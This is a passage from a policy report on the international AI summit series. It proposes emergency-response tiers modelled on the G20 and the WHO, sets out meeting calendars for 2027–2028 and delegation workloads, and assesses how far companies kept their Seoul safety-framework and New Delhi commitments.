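The European Commission has also used powers it already had. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

The summit series played no visible part in any of this. Officials who know each other from the summits may have spoken privately, but the series had no meeting due until June 2027 and no rule for calling one sooner. Two of its former hosts turned to other forums. France used the Security Council, and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The events have raised expectations for the Geneva summit. In his column *Der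 Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Swiss member of parliament Andrey (2026) argues that the summit mustn't end with just a nice group photo.

### How the G20 and the World Health Organization meet in an emergency

The World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the G20's leaders met by video 15 days later. Finance ministers and central bank governors had spoken by video three days earlier. The G20 has no charter and no rule on emergency sessions. Saudi Arabia held the presidency that year, so it consulted the other members and called the leaders' meeting.

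The leaders announced that their countries were putting more than $5 trillion into the world economy. Governments had already promised much of that money at home, so the summit doesn't deserve much credit for it. The tasks that leaders gave their ministers probably mattered more. On 15 April finance ministers agreed to let the poorest countries suspend debt payments to G20 governments, and 48 countries had postponed about $12.9 billion by the end of 2021. Health ministers met four days later but couldn't agree on a joint communiqué, because the American government was in open dispute with the WHO.

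Saudi Arabia could move quickly because the threat was obvious and the finance ministers already worked together. Italy took longer to convene the G20's next emergency session. The leaders met eight weeks after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and the Chinese and Russian presidents did not attend.

The WHO instead relies on written rules, the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. A government that detects a possible emergency assesses whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO's director-general can then convene an emergency committee of outside experts. The committee gives advice, but the director-general decides whether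 to declare an international emergency and recommend measures. These recommendations aren't binding, and they expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

Directors-general had declared eight such emergencies by the end of 2024, and critics have said that some declarations came too late and others too early. The 2014 declaration on Ebola in West Africa came more than four months after Guinea reported its outbreak. The 2009 swine flu turned out milder than many had feared, and critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the committee, whose members' names the WHO had kept secret. In January 2020 the committee was divided over COVID-19, and the director-general waited a week before declaring an emergency. The declaration came early enough to be useful, when there were fewer than 100 known cases outside China, but many governments did little until March, and an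 independent review later called February a "lost month".

G20 leaders can commit money and their whole governments to a response, but they meet between scheduled summits only if the country chairing the G20 wants them to. The WHO's rules set out who can raise an alarm and on what criteria, but governments can ignore it. An AI group could combine rules like the WHO's with a quick way to reach ministers who can act on an alarm.

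### Four ways to respond

The summit series could prepare four kinds of response, from a simple message to a meeting of leaders. The table gives one possible set of rules for a core group of 16 governments.

| Response | Who may call it | Evidence | What participants may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing contacts, within 24 hours | Any member | One credible report, even without confirmation | Nothing. They pass on warnings and questions |
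| Call of officials, within three days | Any two members, or the host | A written account from a government, testing institute or company | How seriously to take the report, who will check it and whom to warn |
| Expert session, within three weeks | The officials, or the co-chairs of the expert meeting | Logs, test results or access to the model | A finding, with options for ministers |
| Extraordinary session, within six weeks | The host, if six members ask for it | The experts' finding, or serious harm that everyone can see | Ministers can order tests, provide money and issue joint advice. Leaders can commit their intelligence services |

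The contact list would cost little and could start before the Geneva summit. Each government would name a technical official and someone who can reach a minister at night. Police forces have used a similar network since 1997, when the G7 countries and Russia set one up so that investigators could ask each other at any hour to preserve electronic evidence. Lists like this go out of date as people change jobs, so someone, perhaps the small permanent staff described earlier, should send a test message twice a year and record who answers.

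Contacts also need to know when to write. The WHO's questions adapt fairly easily to AI. Did the event cause serious harm, or nearly do so? Was it unexpected? Could the same thing happen in another country? Would one government struggle to deal with it alone? If the answer to any two is yes, the contact would have to send a message. The Medicare breach would meet this test even though its direct effects were minor, because it was presumably unexpected and agents can reach other countries' networks just as easily.

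None of the four responses should require consensus to begin. If dialogue requires consensus, as Russia wants, the government with the most to hide can prevent the first phone call. Consensus is more reasonable for a joint statement at the end, and a government that disagrees can stay out of the decision.

As with the interim meetings, decisions should apply only to the governments that take part. They should also lapse after three months unless those governments renew them, so that ministers can't use an emergency to make permanent rules.

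The United States would probably accept the first response more readily than the fourth. It rejects new global structures, but it proposed the alert channel with China. A contact list would require little more than that channel, apart from sending the warning to more countries.

### The cryptographic weaknesses as a test case

The timetable below shows how the four responses could work for the December discovery. It starts on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency gave its public advice, although the US government must have known about the discovery earlier.

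| Date | Response | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | Standing contacts | The American contact confirms to the other 15 governments that the advice follows from a new discovery |
| 4 December | Call of officials | Officials agree on advice for their own sensitive networks and ask Britain, which has seen the evidence, to describe its checks |
| 16 December | Expert session | A few cryptographers with security clearance examine the attack. The others get a list of systems to replace first |
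| 13 January 2027 | Ministers, by video | Ministers set a date for switching government networks and find the money for it |
| 21 June 2027 | Geneva summit | Leaders review progress, unless an actual attack forces them to meet earlier |

Ministers would decide after six weeks, more than five months before Geneva. They could also compare themselves with Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both brought their switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027.

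The call on 4 December is the easiest step to defend. Every government could give its network operators the same advice without knowing how the attack works. The call would also come a day before the companies' announcement, so officials could answer questions from banks and hospitals when the news broke.

The expert session is much harder, because an unpublished weakness in encryption is valuable to any intelligence service and China is in the suggested core group. The United States is very unlikely to show the method to Chinese cryptographers, and might not show it to all of its allies. Even a list of systems to replace first could help an attacker guess which algorithm is weak. In practice, two or three governments would check the result and the rest would have to trust them. A country that didn't trust them would want more than this, but it would still learn that the matter was serious,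 which is more than it would get from a press statement.

An extraordinary leaders' session would have been a mistake in this case and might have caused more alarm than the discovery did. The newer encryption standards already exist, the companies saw no immediate threat, and ministers can pay for the switch.

The expert session would have been the useful step for Mythos. With a call in late April and a session three weeks later, testers could have given ministers a view on safeguards by mid-May, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. They would have needed Anthropic to give them access to the model.

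### False alarms

Serious incidents are rare among the reports that contacts might receive, so even a fairly good filter lets through many false alarms. Suppose the contacts get 40 reports a year, two of them serious, and officials escalate 90% of the serious reports and 10% of the harmless ones. On average, they would escalate 1.8 serious reports and 3.8 harmless ones a year, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false.

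That is tolerable for a one-hour call, but leaders would soon stop coming. If experts then examine the escalated reports with the same accuracy, about 1.6 serious cases and 0.4 harmless ones reach ministers, so only about one alarm in five is false. However, the two filters together miss 19% of the serious cases, up from 10% with one. These figures are also based on experts and officials making independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both rely on the same company's account. In an obvious emergency, members should therefore be able to skip the experts and go straight to ministers.

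### Disputed thresholds

The leaders who signed the September call want states to meet when AI crosses "capability thresholds", but governments have never agreed on any, despite the plan ministers made in Seoul. If an emergency meeting depends on a precise threshold, governments can spend the emergency arguing about whether a model has crossed it.

A meeting that only has to decide what to investigate doesn't need that precision. The rule that any two members can call a meeting replaces a technical threshold with a political one. Two governments may well use it to embarrass a third, but the other members can end a pointless meeting after ten minutes.

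Deciding how to respond requires someone to settle disagreements. At the WHO, the director-general has the final say, and in 2022 he declared mpox an emergency even though most of the emergency committee advised against it. Governments are unlikely to give anyone that power over AI without a treaty, so each minister would have to decide whether the experts' evidence justified action in their own country.

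### Secrets held by a company or a government

Nobody reported the Medicare breach to the Australian government for up to three months. A contact list would have helped only if OpenAI had told Australia or another government willing to pass on the warning. Governments would therefore need national rules that require companies to report serious incidents by a deadline, including to a foreign victim's government.

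Nobody can compel a government to share information it is keeping secret. The WHO can partly work around this by acting on press reports and other unofficial sources, and asking the country concerned to confirm them within 24 hours. A country can miss that deadline even with a treaty behind it. The WHO asked China about the Wuhan outbreak on 1 January 2020 and got its answer two days later. But a formal question creates a record, and a government that ignores it has to explain its silence later. AI contacts could likewise ask a government to confirm a published claim about a model, and summit staff could keep a list of unanswered questions.

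### Small groups will usually act first

A sceptic could fairly argue that these arrangements are unnecessary, because a few governments that trust each other will always act before 16 can. The events of 2026 mostly support this. The United States briefed Britain on the cryptographic discovery before the public announcement. Washington and Beijing agreed in principle on their own channel in less than a week, while the Security Council heard speeches. National authorities can also act without any meeting, as some campaigners would prefer. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes the calls for coordination but wants every country to license AI companies immediately.

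Small groups of governments should handle the first few days of a response, especially when the evidence is secret. But hospitals and banks in countries that weren't briefed use much of the same encryption, and an attacker can target the least prepared. American and British officials can't replace software in Nairobi or Jakarta. China's complaint about cliques becomes more persuasive each time other countries learn of a danger from the news.

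Allies could therefore act first and promise to warn the wider group within three days, sharing as much detail as is safe. Governments outside the core group should get the practical advice at the same time, even if they don't join the call. The warning would probably be vague, and the United States might still refuse to make it a duty. But it would have given an official in Kenya, who is on neither the American briefing list nor the suggested core list, a reason to start checking the country's networks before the companies' announcement.

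## Drawing up a calendar for 2027 and 2028

Governments can schedule all of the work except emergency responses, but any new meeting has to fit around those that the same officials already attend. The table lists the main existing meetings. Dates marked "probably" are guesses based on recent years.

| Event | 2026 | 2027 | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | 16–21 February, New Delhi | 21–22 June, Geneva | Governments, companies and others of the host's choice |
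| G7 summit | 15–17 June, Évian | Probably June, United States | Seven rich democracies and the EU, with guests |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6–7 July, Geneva | 3–4 May, New York | All UN member states, companies, researchers and civil society |
| AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | 7–10 July, Geneva | Probably July, Geneva | UN agencies, governments and companies |
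| World AI Conference | 17–20 July, Shanghai | Probably July, Shanghai | Chinese ministries, foreign governments and companies |
| G20 summit | December, United States | Probably November, United Kingdom | Large economies, the EU and the African Union |

Some newer initiatives split countries into camps. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and it will probably be based there. Tanner and colleagues report from an expert discussion that its 29 signatories include no Western countries and few African ones, and that speakers thought it was more about appearances than commitments. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026. If the United States holds another summit there on the same dates in 2027,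 ministers will have two days to travel from Geneva.

### The UN Global Dialogue

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and is held alongside an existing UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its seven subjects range from safe AI and human rights to open-source software, but exclude military uses. All 193 member states may attend, and 163 sent delegations to the first session, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers attended.

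The Dialogue doesn't negotiate texts. Instead, each year two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. The UN's FAQ on the Dialogue describes this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing. In their 2026 summary, published two months after the session, the co-chairs wrote that governments still disagreed about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. A core group of 16 would reach agreement more easily but have less legitimacy.

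The co-chairs of the second session, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have a more difficult task. They must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, and they have six and a half months between their appointment and the session. The first Dialogue took eight months to prepare and didn't need an agreed text.

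A third session isn't certain. In the founding resolution, governments decided to hold the Dialogue annually, but they named events to hold it alongside only for 2026 and 2027. The General Assembly may also reconsider the Dialogue's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. The UN describes the Dialogue as a recurring annual event, but participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised understood that its mandate covered only one more session. The resolution fits the UN's description better, though governments could still end the Dialogue at the review.

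Tanner and colleagues place that review in May 2027, alongside the second session. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the date as September 2027, which fits the resolution because the General Assembly session named there opens that month. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warns that governments may settle the review's scope before a new UN secretary-general takes office on 1 January 2027.

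The summit series can therefore use the Dialogue in 2027 but shouldn't depend on it in 2028. The New York session falls seven weeks before the Geneva summit, so Swiss officials could use it to brief every UN member on the draft agenda. It would be too late to add a new subject, but governments outside the core group could still object to parts of the agenda before the leaders arrive.

### Attaching interim meetings to existing events

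Holding an interim meeting beside an existing event could reduce travel and staffing. If an official from a small government is already flying to Geneva for AI for Good, staying two extra days means paying for a hotel room instead of another flight. The larger event has also arranged security and interpreters. The UN already groups meetings this way. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, describes the Dialogue, AI for Good and the World Summit on the Information Society Forum as parts of one "Geneva Digital Week" in July 2026.

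That week also shows the drawback, which is that the events overlap. The Dialogue lasted two days, AI for Good four and the information society forum five, making 11 event days between Monday and Friday. A government with one delegate could cover at most five of them. The Dialogue alone had 59 side events. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre of global AI policy* (2026) called it a "tightly packed week". Such a schedule helps delegates meet people but makes it hard to spend two days on test results.

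An attached meeting may also get the wrong participants. Governments take part in the Dialogue through their UN missions, and diplomats there rarely run AI tests. A meeting beside the Shanghai conference would be convenient for Chinese experts, but American officials would probably be reluctant to come. The larger event's organisers also choose the date. If AI for Good takes place in early July 2027, it will come about two weeks after the Geneva summit, far too soon for experts to answer the questions leaders ask there.

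The savings are fairly small, too. If a trip costs 2,000 francs per person, a delegation of two saves 4,000 francs by combining two meetings, but its officials still have to read all the papers. Velasco and colleagues take the more modest position that the summit schedule should avoid clashes with other international processes.

A reasonable rule is to attach a meeting to another event only if the same people are already going and the date suits the work. The handover between hosts qualifies because both teams will be at the summit, and so does a briefing at the Dialogue for governments outside the core group. The expert and ministerial meetings usually don't qualify.

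### A subject that other forums don't cover

Good dates won't help if leaders see no reason to come. Before the Paris summit, the Oxford memo's first author argued in a separate article that the series therefore needed its own subject, or "niche". Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, lists six other high-level events that already competed for the same people, including the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum. Leaders and company heads can't attend them all, so they will skip a summit that offers nothing distinct. A broad agenda also makes a summit less productive, because its most senior participants can't engage deeply with five subjects in two days.

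She proposes that the series find its niche by giving companies and civil society a substantial role, concentrating on advanced AI, and aligning its agenda with the work of the AI safety institutes.

The record since then only partly supports her prediction about attendance. New Delhi had a very broad agenda and still attracted about twice as many leaders as the leaders' session at Bletchley, though they had little to decide. A broad summit can apparently attract leaders who want to be seen there, but that doesn't mean they will work on a difficult text.

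Other forums now also bring AI companies together with governments. In 2026, the G7 and the UN Security Council both invited the heads of AI companies. That July, the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include company executives and heads of state, held its first meeting. Velasco had thought the companies' promises in Seoul could not have come from a more state-focused forum such as the G7 or G20.

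The link to the testing institutes is now the hardest of the three parts for another forum to copy. The G7 has no seat for China, and the UN Dialogue has no meeting where people who run tests compare results and recommend a method. An AI summit that began with such a recommendation, and that both the United States and China attended, would offer leaders something they can't easily get elsewhere. This is a good reason to protect the expert meeting when organisers have to save money. But a narrow subject gives countries that mainly want computing power and training less reason to attend. They would need the wider track that Velasco and colleagues proposed, or the UN Dialogue if it survives.

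### From Geneva to the Emirates

The date of the next handover is uncertain because reports on the Emirates' summit, such as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), give the year but no month. The calendar below therefore has two versions, one with a nine-month gap after Geneva and one with a twelve-month gap. All dates after the Geneva summit are hypothetical.

| Step | Summit in March 2028 | Summit in June 2028 | Reason for the date |
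|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva summit | 21–22 June 2027 | 21–22 June 2027 | Leaders give experts their questions |
| Handover | 23 June | 23 June | Both hosts' teams are still in Geneva |
| Agenda for the interim meetings closes | 16 August | 20 September | Leaves a week to send out papers and three weeks to read them |
| Expert meeting | 15–16 September | 19–20 October | Early enough for ministers to use the answers |
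| Ministerial meeting | 13 October | 16 November | Four weeks for officials to work out costs and check the law |
| Agenda deadline for the summit | 21 November | 21 February 2028 | Four months before leaders meet |
| First sherpa round, online | 1–2 December | 7–8 March | Agree on an outline soon after the deadline |
| Second sherpa round, online | 18–19 January 2028 | 18–19 April | Reduce the number of disputed sentences |
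| Third sherpa round, in person | 7–8 March | 6–7 June | Settle the rest two weeks before the summit |
| Reserved date for ministers, by video | 11 January | 1 March | Falls in the long gap between the ministerial meeting and the summit |
| Summit in the Emirates | 21–22 March | 21–22 June | Leaders decide and set new questions |

The Swiss team needs only a day to hand over its list of promises, negotiating records and contacts. If the following host is known by then, it should attend the handover too.

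The ministerial meeting has to come before the summit's agenda deadline, or its results can't easily reach the leaders. In the March version it comes less than six weeks before, so ministers have little time to return to an unresolved dispute. The June version leaves 14 weeks.

Holidays limit the choice of sherpa dates. In 2028 the Chinese New Year falls on 26 January, and Ramadan should last from about 28 January to 25 February. A round in mid-January avoids both, and the final round in early March comes after Ramadan. The weak point of the March version is that experts would have to write their papers in August, when much of Europe is on holiday. Leaders could lighten the work by asking them one question instead of three.

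The reserved date is for problems that can't wait for the summit but don't justify an emergency session. Ministers would keep two hours free, and the host would cancel two weeks ahead if nobody had proposed a subject. In both versions the date comes a week before a sherpa round, so sherpas could still add the result to the leaders' text. In the June version it also comes nine days after the agenda deadline, so ministers could add an important item that just missed the deadline.

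An interim meeting at which ministers can take decisions cuts the longest decision delay from 13 months to just under 8 for a March summit, and from 16 months to 9 for a June one. The average delay falls less, from 8.5 months to about 5 for March and from 10 months to about 6 for June. These figures exclude the effect of the reserved date, which would shorten some delays further.

March seems the more likely of the two months, because the Emirates tends to hold large conferences in the cooler part of the year. For the same reason, the summit could take place in late 2028. Organisers would then need a second pair of expert and ministerial meetings, since one pair can't cover a gap of 16 to 18 months. If the summit came after the American election on 7 November, the United States might also be represented by an outgoing administration whose promises its successor could ignore.

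### The burden on a small delegation

A rough count of the burden is possible for a government where one official does nearly all the work on AI diplomacy. It depends on these assumptions:

| Meeting | Meeting days | Weeks of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Summit | 2 | 4 |
| Sherpa round | 2 | 1 |
| Quarterly virtual meeting | 1 | 1 |
| Expert meeting | 2 | 3 |
| Ministerial meeting | 1 | 2 |

Every summit has three sherpa rounds, the last of them in person. The totals below are per year.

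| Schedule | Meeting days | Weeks of preparation | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit every two years | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Annual summit with four virtual meetings | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| Summit every six months | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Annual summit with interim meetings, for a core member | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| Annual summit with interim meetings, for a government outside the core group | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Preparation takes far more time than the meetings do. A core member's official would spend 12 of about 46 working weeks on it, roughly a quarter of the year. The same official probably also covers the UN Dialogue. If the Emirates' summit is in March, those 12 weeks have to fit into nine months and would take about a third of the official's time over that period.

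The difference between 11 and 12 weeks means little. The 11-week schedule would take only nine weeks if each virtual meeting needed half a week of preparation instead of a full week, and 13 weeks if each needed a week and a half. The result for six-monthly summits is more reliable. They demand the most preparation from a core member as long as a second summit and its sherpa rounds take more preparation than an expert meeting and a ministerial meeting, which is very likely.

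Governments outside the core group have the least work under an annual schedule, but only because they don't attend the interim meetings. A country like Kenya might accept five more weeks of work for a seat at them. Paying for a second official would help such a country more than travel support, which the UN already arranges for some participants in the Dialogue.

### What to cut first

If money runs short, organisers should move meetings online before cancelling any. Ministers can choose between prepared options by video, and sherpas can hold their final round online if few disputes remain. These changes would save a core member two of its four trips a year, though some compromises are harder to reach online.

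If officials' time runs short, organisers should cut the second sherpa round first. Governments could send written comments on the draft instead, which would save two meeting days and perhaps part of the preparation week. If time is still short, organisers should reduce the experts' questions from three to one, which might shorten the experts' preparation from three weeks to one without cancelling any meetings.

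The ministerial meeting is the next one to consider dropping, provided that ministers still have to answer the experts in writing by a fixed date. In a written answer, ministers can approve an institute's budget or order it to use a new test. Written answers are a poor way to settle a dispute about who pays, so organisers should keep the meeting in years when the experts expect such a dispute.

The expert meeting should be the last interim meeting to be cancelled, because ministers and leaders can't easily do its work themselves. Cancelling the handover or the reserved date would save almost nothing. The handover takes one day for people who are already in the same city, and the reserved date requires time from core members only if ministers use it, in which case each spends about a day on the meeting and a week preparing.

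## Checking whether the meetings produce results

Before organisers cut a meeting, they should find out whether it has achieved anything. They can judge this better by separating the meeting's outputs, such as texts and reports, from conduct, meaning what governments and companies do afterwards, and from effects, such as lower risk or a faster response. Counting declarations isn't enough, because a good text may not change anyone's behaviour, and companies can keep a promise without making anyone safer.

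| | Example: the common cyberattack test | What organisers can measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Ministers adopt a method | Whether the text appeared on time, with an owner and a date for each task | Texts are easy to produce |
| Conduct | Institutes run the test on new models | Models tested, money spent, results shared | Companies and institutes hold much of the evidence |
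| Effects | Governments learn of a dangerous ability sooner | Days from discovery to warning, and from warning to decision | Few cases, and many other causes |

The number of AI incidents is a poor measure of effects because it rises when reporting improves. The delay before a government learns of an incident is more useful. In the Medicare case, up to three months passed before the Australian government heard of the breach, and governments could record this delay for every later incident. But with only a few serious incidents a year, it would take a long time to tell a real improvement from luck, so for now most of the usable evidence is about conduct rather than effects.

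### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best test case, because companies promised something specific by a known date. Sixteen companies signed them at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government last updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

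Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit. The company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, give examples, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it couldn't keep a model below them, it would not develop or deploy that model. It also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in checking its work. A company could change its approach if it published its reasons.

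### How many kept the promise

A few weeks after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. METR's December 2025 update listed the same twelve companies.

According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six companies have no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework is for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of 20 companies in default, apparently including IBM and Samsung. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

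The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test to the original 16 companies, checking whether each had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, it reported that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. No government had published a comparable count. The ITU cited the group's tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

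METR's December review also records which frameworks contain the most important terms, namely capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Question | Assessed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company published a framework? | METR, March and December 2025 | 12 of 20 |
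| Does it have thresholds and both kinds of halting condition? | Count from METR's December review | 6 of 20 |
| Has the company fulfilled every part of the promise? | The Midas Project, February 2025 | 10 of the original 16 had not |

So "did the companies keep their promise?" can get an answer of 60% or 30%, depending on whether a document is enough.

### How good the frameworks are

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates companies' risk management. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard,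 and firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others reviewed the results.

The median total score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, so its score is for an older version.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach, so these scores look worse than they are. It is fairer to compare companies with what their competitors already do. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Doing so would mostly require firmer promises and clearer responsibilities rather than new science.

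A central part of the Seoul promise was that companies would define what risk they would find intolerable, but all twelve scored below 25% on this, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Some companies also later weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation, although the Seoul text requires one.

The ranking is less reliable. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also counted what companies do outside their frameworks. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it would be a problem in an official review.

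A framework also shows only what a company has promised to do. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. The draft framework had contained specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests in July 2025. The final version came out the next month without those thresholds.

The same problem arises outside summits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the American government in 2023, using only what they had disclosed. The average score was 53%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, but an outsider couldn't know.

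### Did the Paris deadline cause publication?

The timing suggests that the deadline helped. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found four companies with frameworks in September 2024. METR counted twelve by March 2025 and still twelve that December. By these counts, eight companies published frameworks in the six months around the deadline, and none did in the following nine.

Not all twelve frameworks can be credited to the Seoul promise, though. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, OpenAI's from December 2023 and Google DeepMind's from May 2024. Each came out within about two months of the Bletchley or Seoul summit, so the summits may have influenced these companies too, but public concern about AI was also high at the time.

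Law is another possible cause. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the governor signed it in September 2025, too late to explain the early frameworks. The EU's AI Act is a more likely cause. It was in force before the Paris summit, and companies had seen drafts of a code of practice under which signatories would give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company that expected to write a framework for regulators anyway would lose little by publishing it in time for Paris.

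Competition may also have played a part. Once the three best-known developers had frameworks, a company without one could look careless to customers and recruits. But this pressure wasn't tied to a date, so it doesn't explain why so many frameworks appeared around the summit.

The UK AI Security Institute also held an expert conference in November 2024 to help companies carry out the Seoul commitments. It was in effect an interim meeting on a single promise, and one topic was what companies without a framework found difficult and what resources they needed.

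The French hosts did much less to follow up. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that the official programme in Paris included no follow-up with the companies. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the companies presented their frameworks at events that participants had hastily organised in hotels around the city.

The deadline probably determined when several companies published their frameworks, but it is much less clear whether they would have published without it. Companies that signed were presumably more willing to publish than those that didn't, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have published no framework. Nobody at the summit asked about missing frameworks, so the eight signatories that had missed the deadline had little reason to hurry afterwards.

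### The New Delhi commitments

The promises companies made in New Delhi are harder to check. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket AI.

AI companies made two voluntary pledges in the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. The first is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, which should help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity (IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). The second is to strengthen testing across languages and cultural contexts. Published accounts give no deadline for either, and no minimum amount of data or number of languages.

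It is difficult to say what the companies have delivered, because Anthropic had been publishing usage data since February 2025 and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. If either company publishes more, it will have kept its promise, but it may only be continuing what it already did. A stricter promise would have specified the data governments lacked, such as use by occupation in each country, and a date for the first release.

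The testing promise has a similar problem. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomes it as a major step but warns that it could become a box-checking exercise. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test. A company could translate an English health test into Hindi and report that it had tested in Hindi, even if the questions left out what Indian patients ask about tuberculosis. The paper calls for independent testers and regular publication of detailed results.

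No official body is responsible for checking whether the meetings produce results. The Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at the National Law University Delhi, criticised the New Delhi declaration for not setting up a way to track voluntary commitments. Nobody seems to have published a count of what the nine companies have done since February 2026.

### A review at the interim meeting

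Velasco and colleagues want interim meetings to track progress on earlier promises but don't say how. The simplest way would be to keep a public register that lists each promise with an owner, a date and the evidence that would show it had been kept. The entries below apply this to three past promises.

| Promise | Owner | Date | Evidence | Entry today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Each of 20 companies | 10 February 2025 | A public document with the promised contents | 12 published as of December 2025, 8 overdue |
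| Develop proposals for risk thresholds (Seoul) | Ministers, with nobody in charge | Paris summit | A written proposal | None in the Paris statement |
| Publish usage data (New Delhi) | At least nine companies | None | Not defined | Cannot be judged |

Filling in the register at the summit would help the host separate commitments from other announcements. If a company won't accept a date or describe the evidence, the host can still let it make an announcement, but shouldn't list the announcement as a commitment.

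The people who made a promise should report on it first, since they know most about it, but their reports need checking. In an update for the Paris summit, OpenAI described itself as a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments had endorsed. The mistake was harmless, but nobody was responsible for correcting it.

An outside reviewer would then check each report against a few yes-or-no questions. For the Seoul frameworks there could be six:

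1. Has the company published a framework?
2. Does it set thresholds for intolerable risk?
3. Does it give specific examples of such risks?
4. Does it commit the company to stop development or deployment if safeguards fail?
5. Does it explain what part outsiders play?
6. Has the company given public reasons for any changes?

With 20 companies, that makes 120 answers, which one person could finish in 60 hours at half an hour each. Stelling and colleagues needed 780 scores and more than 100,000 words of reasoning. Their research is valuable, but it is far too much for ministers to discuss in an hour. The register could link to such studies without adopting their scores.

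A separate review could check whether companies follow their frameworks, but it would need access to internal records. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission one. The register could record whether they do, who carries out the review and how much of the result they publish.

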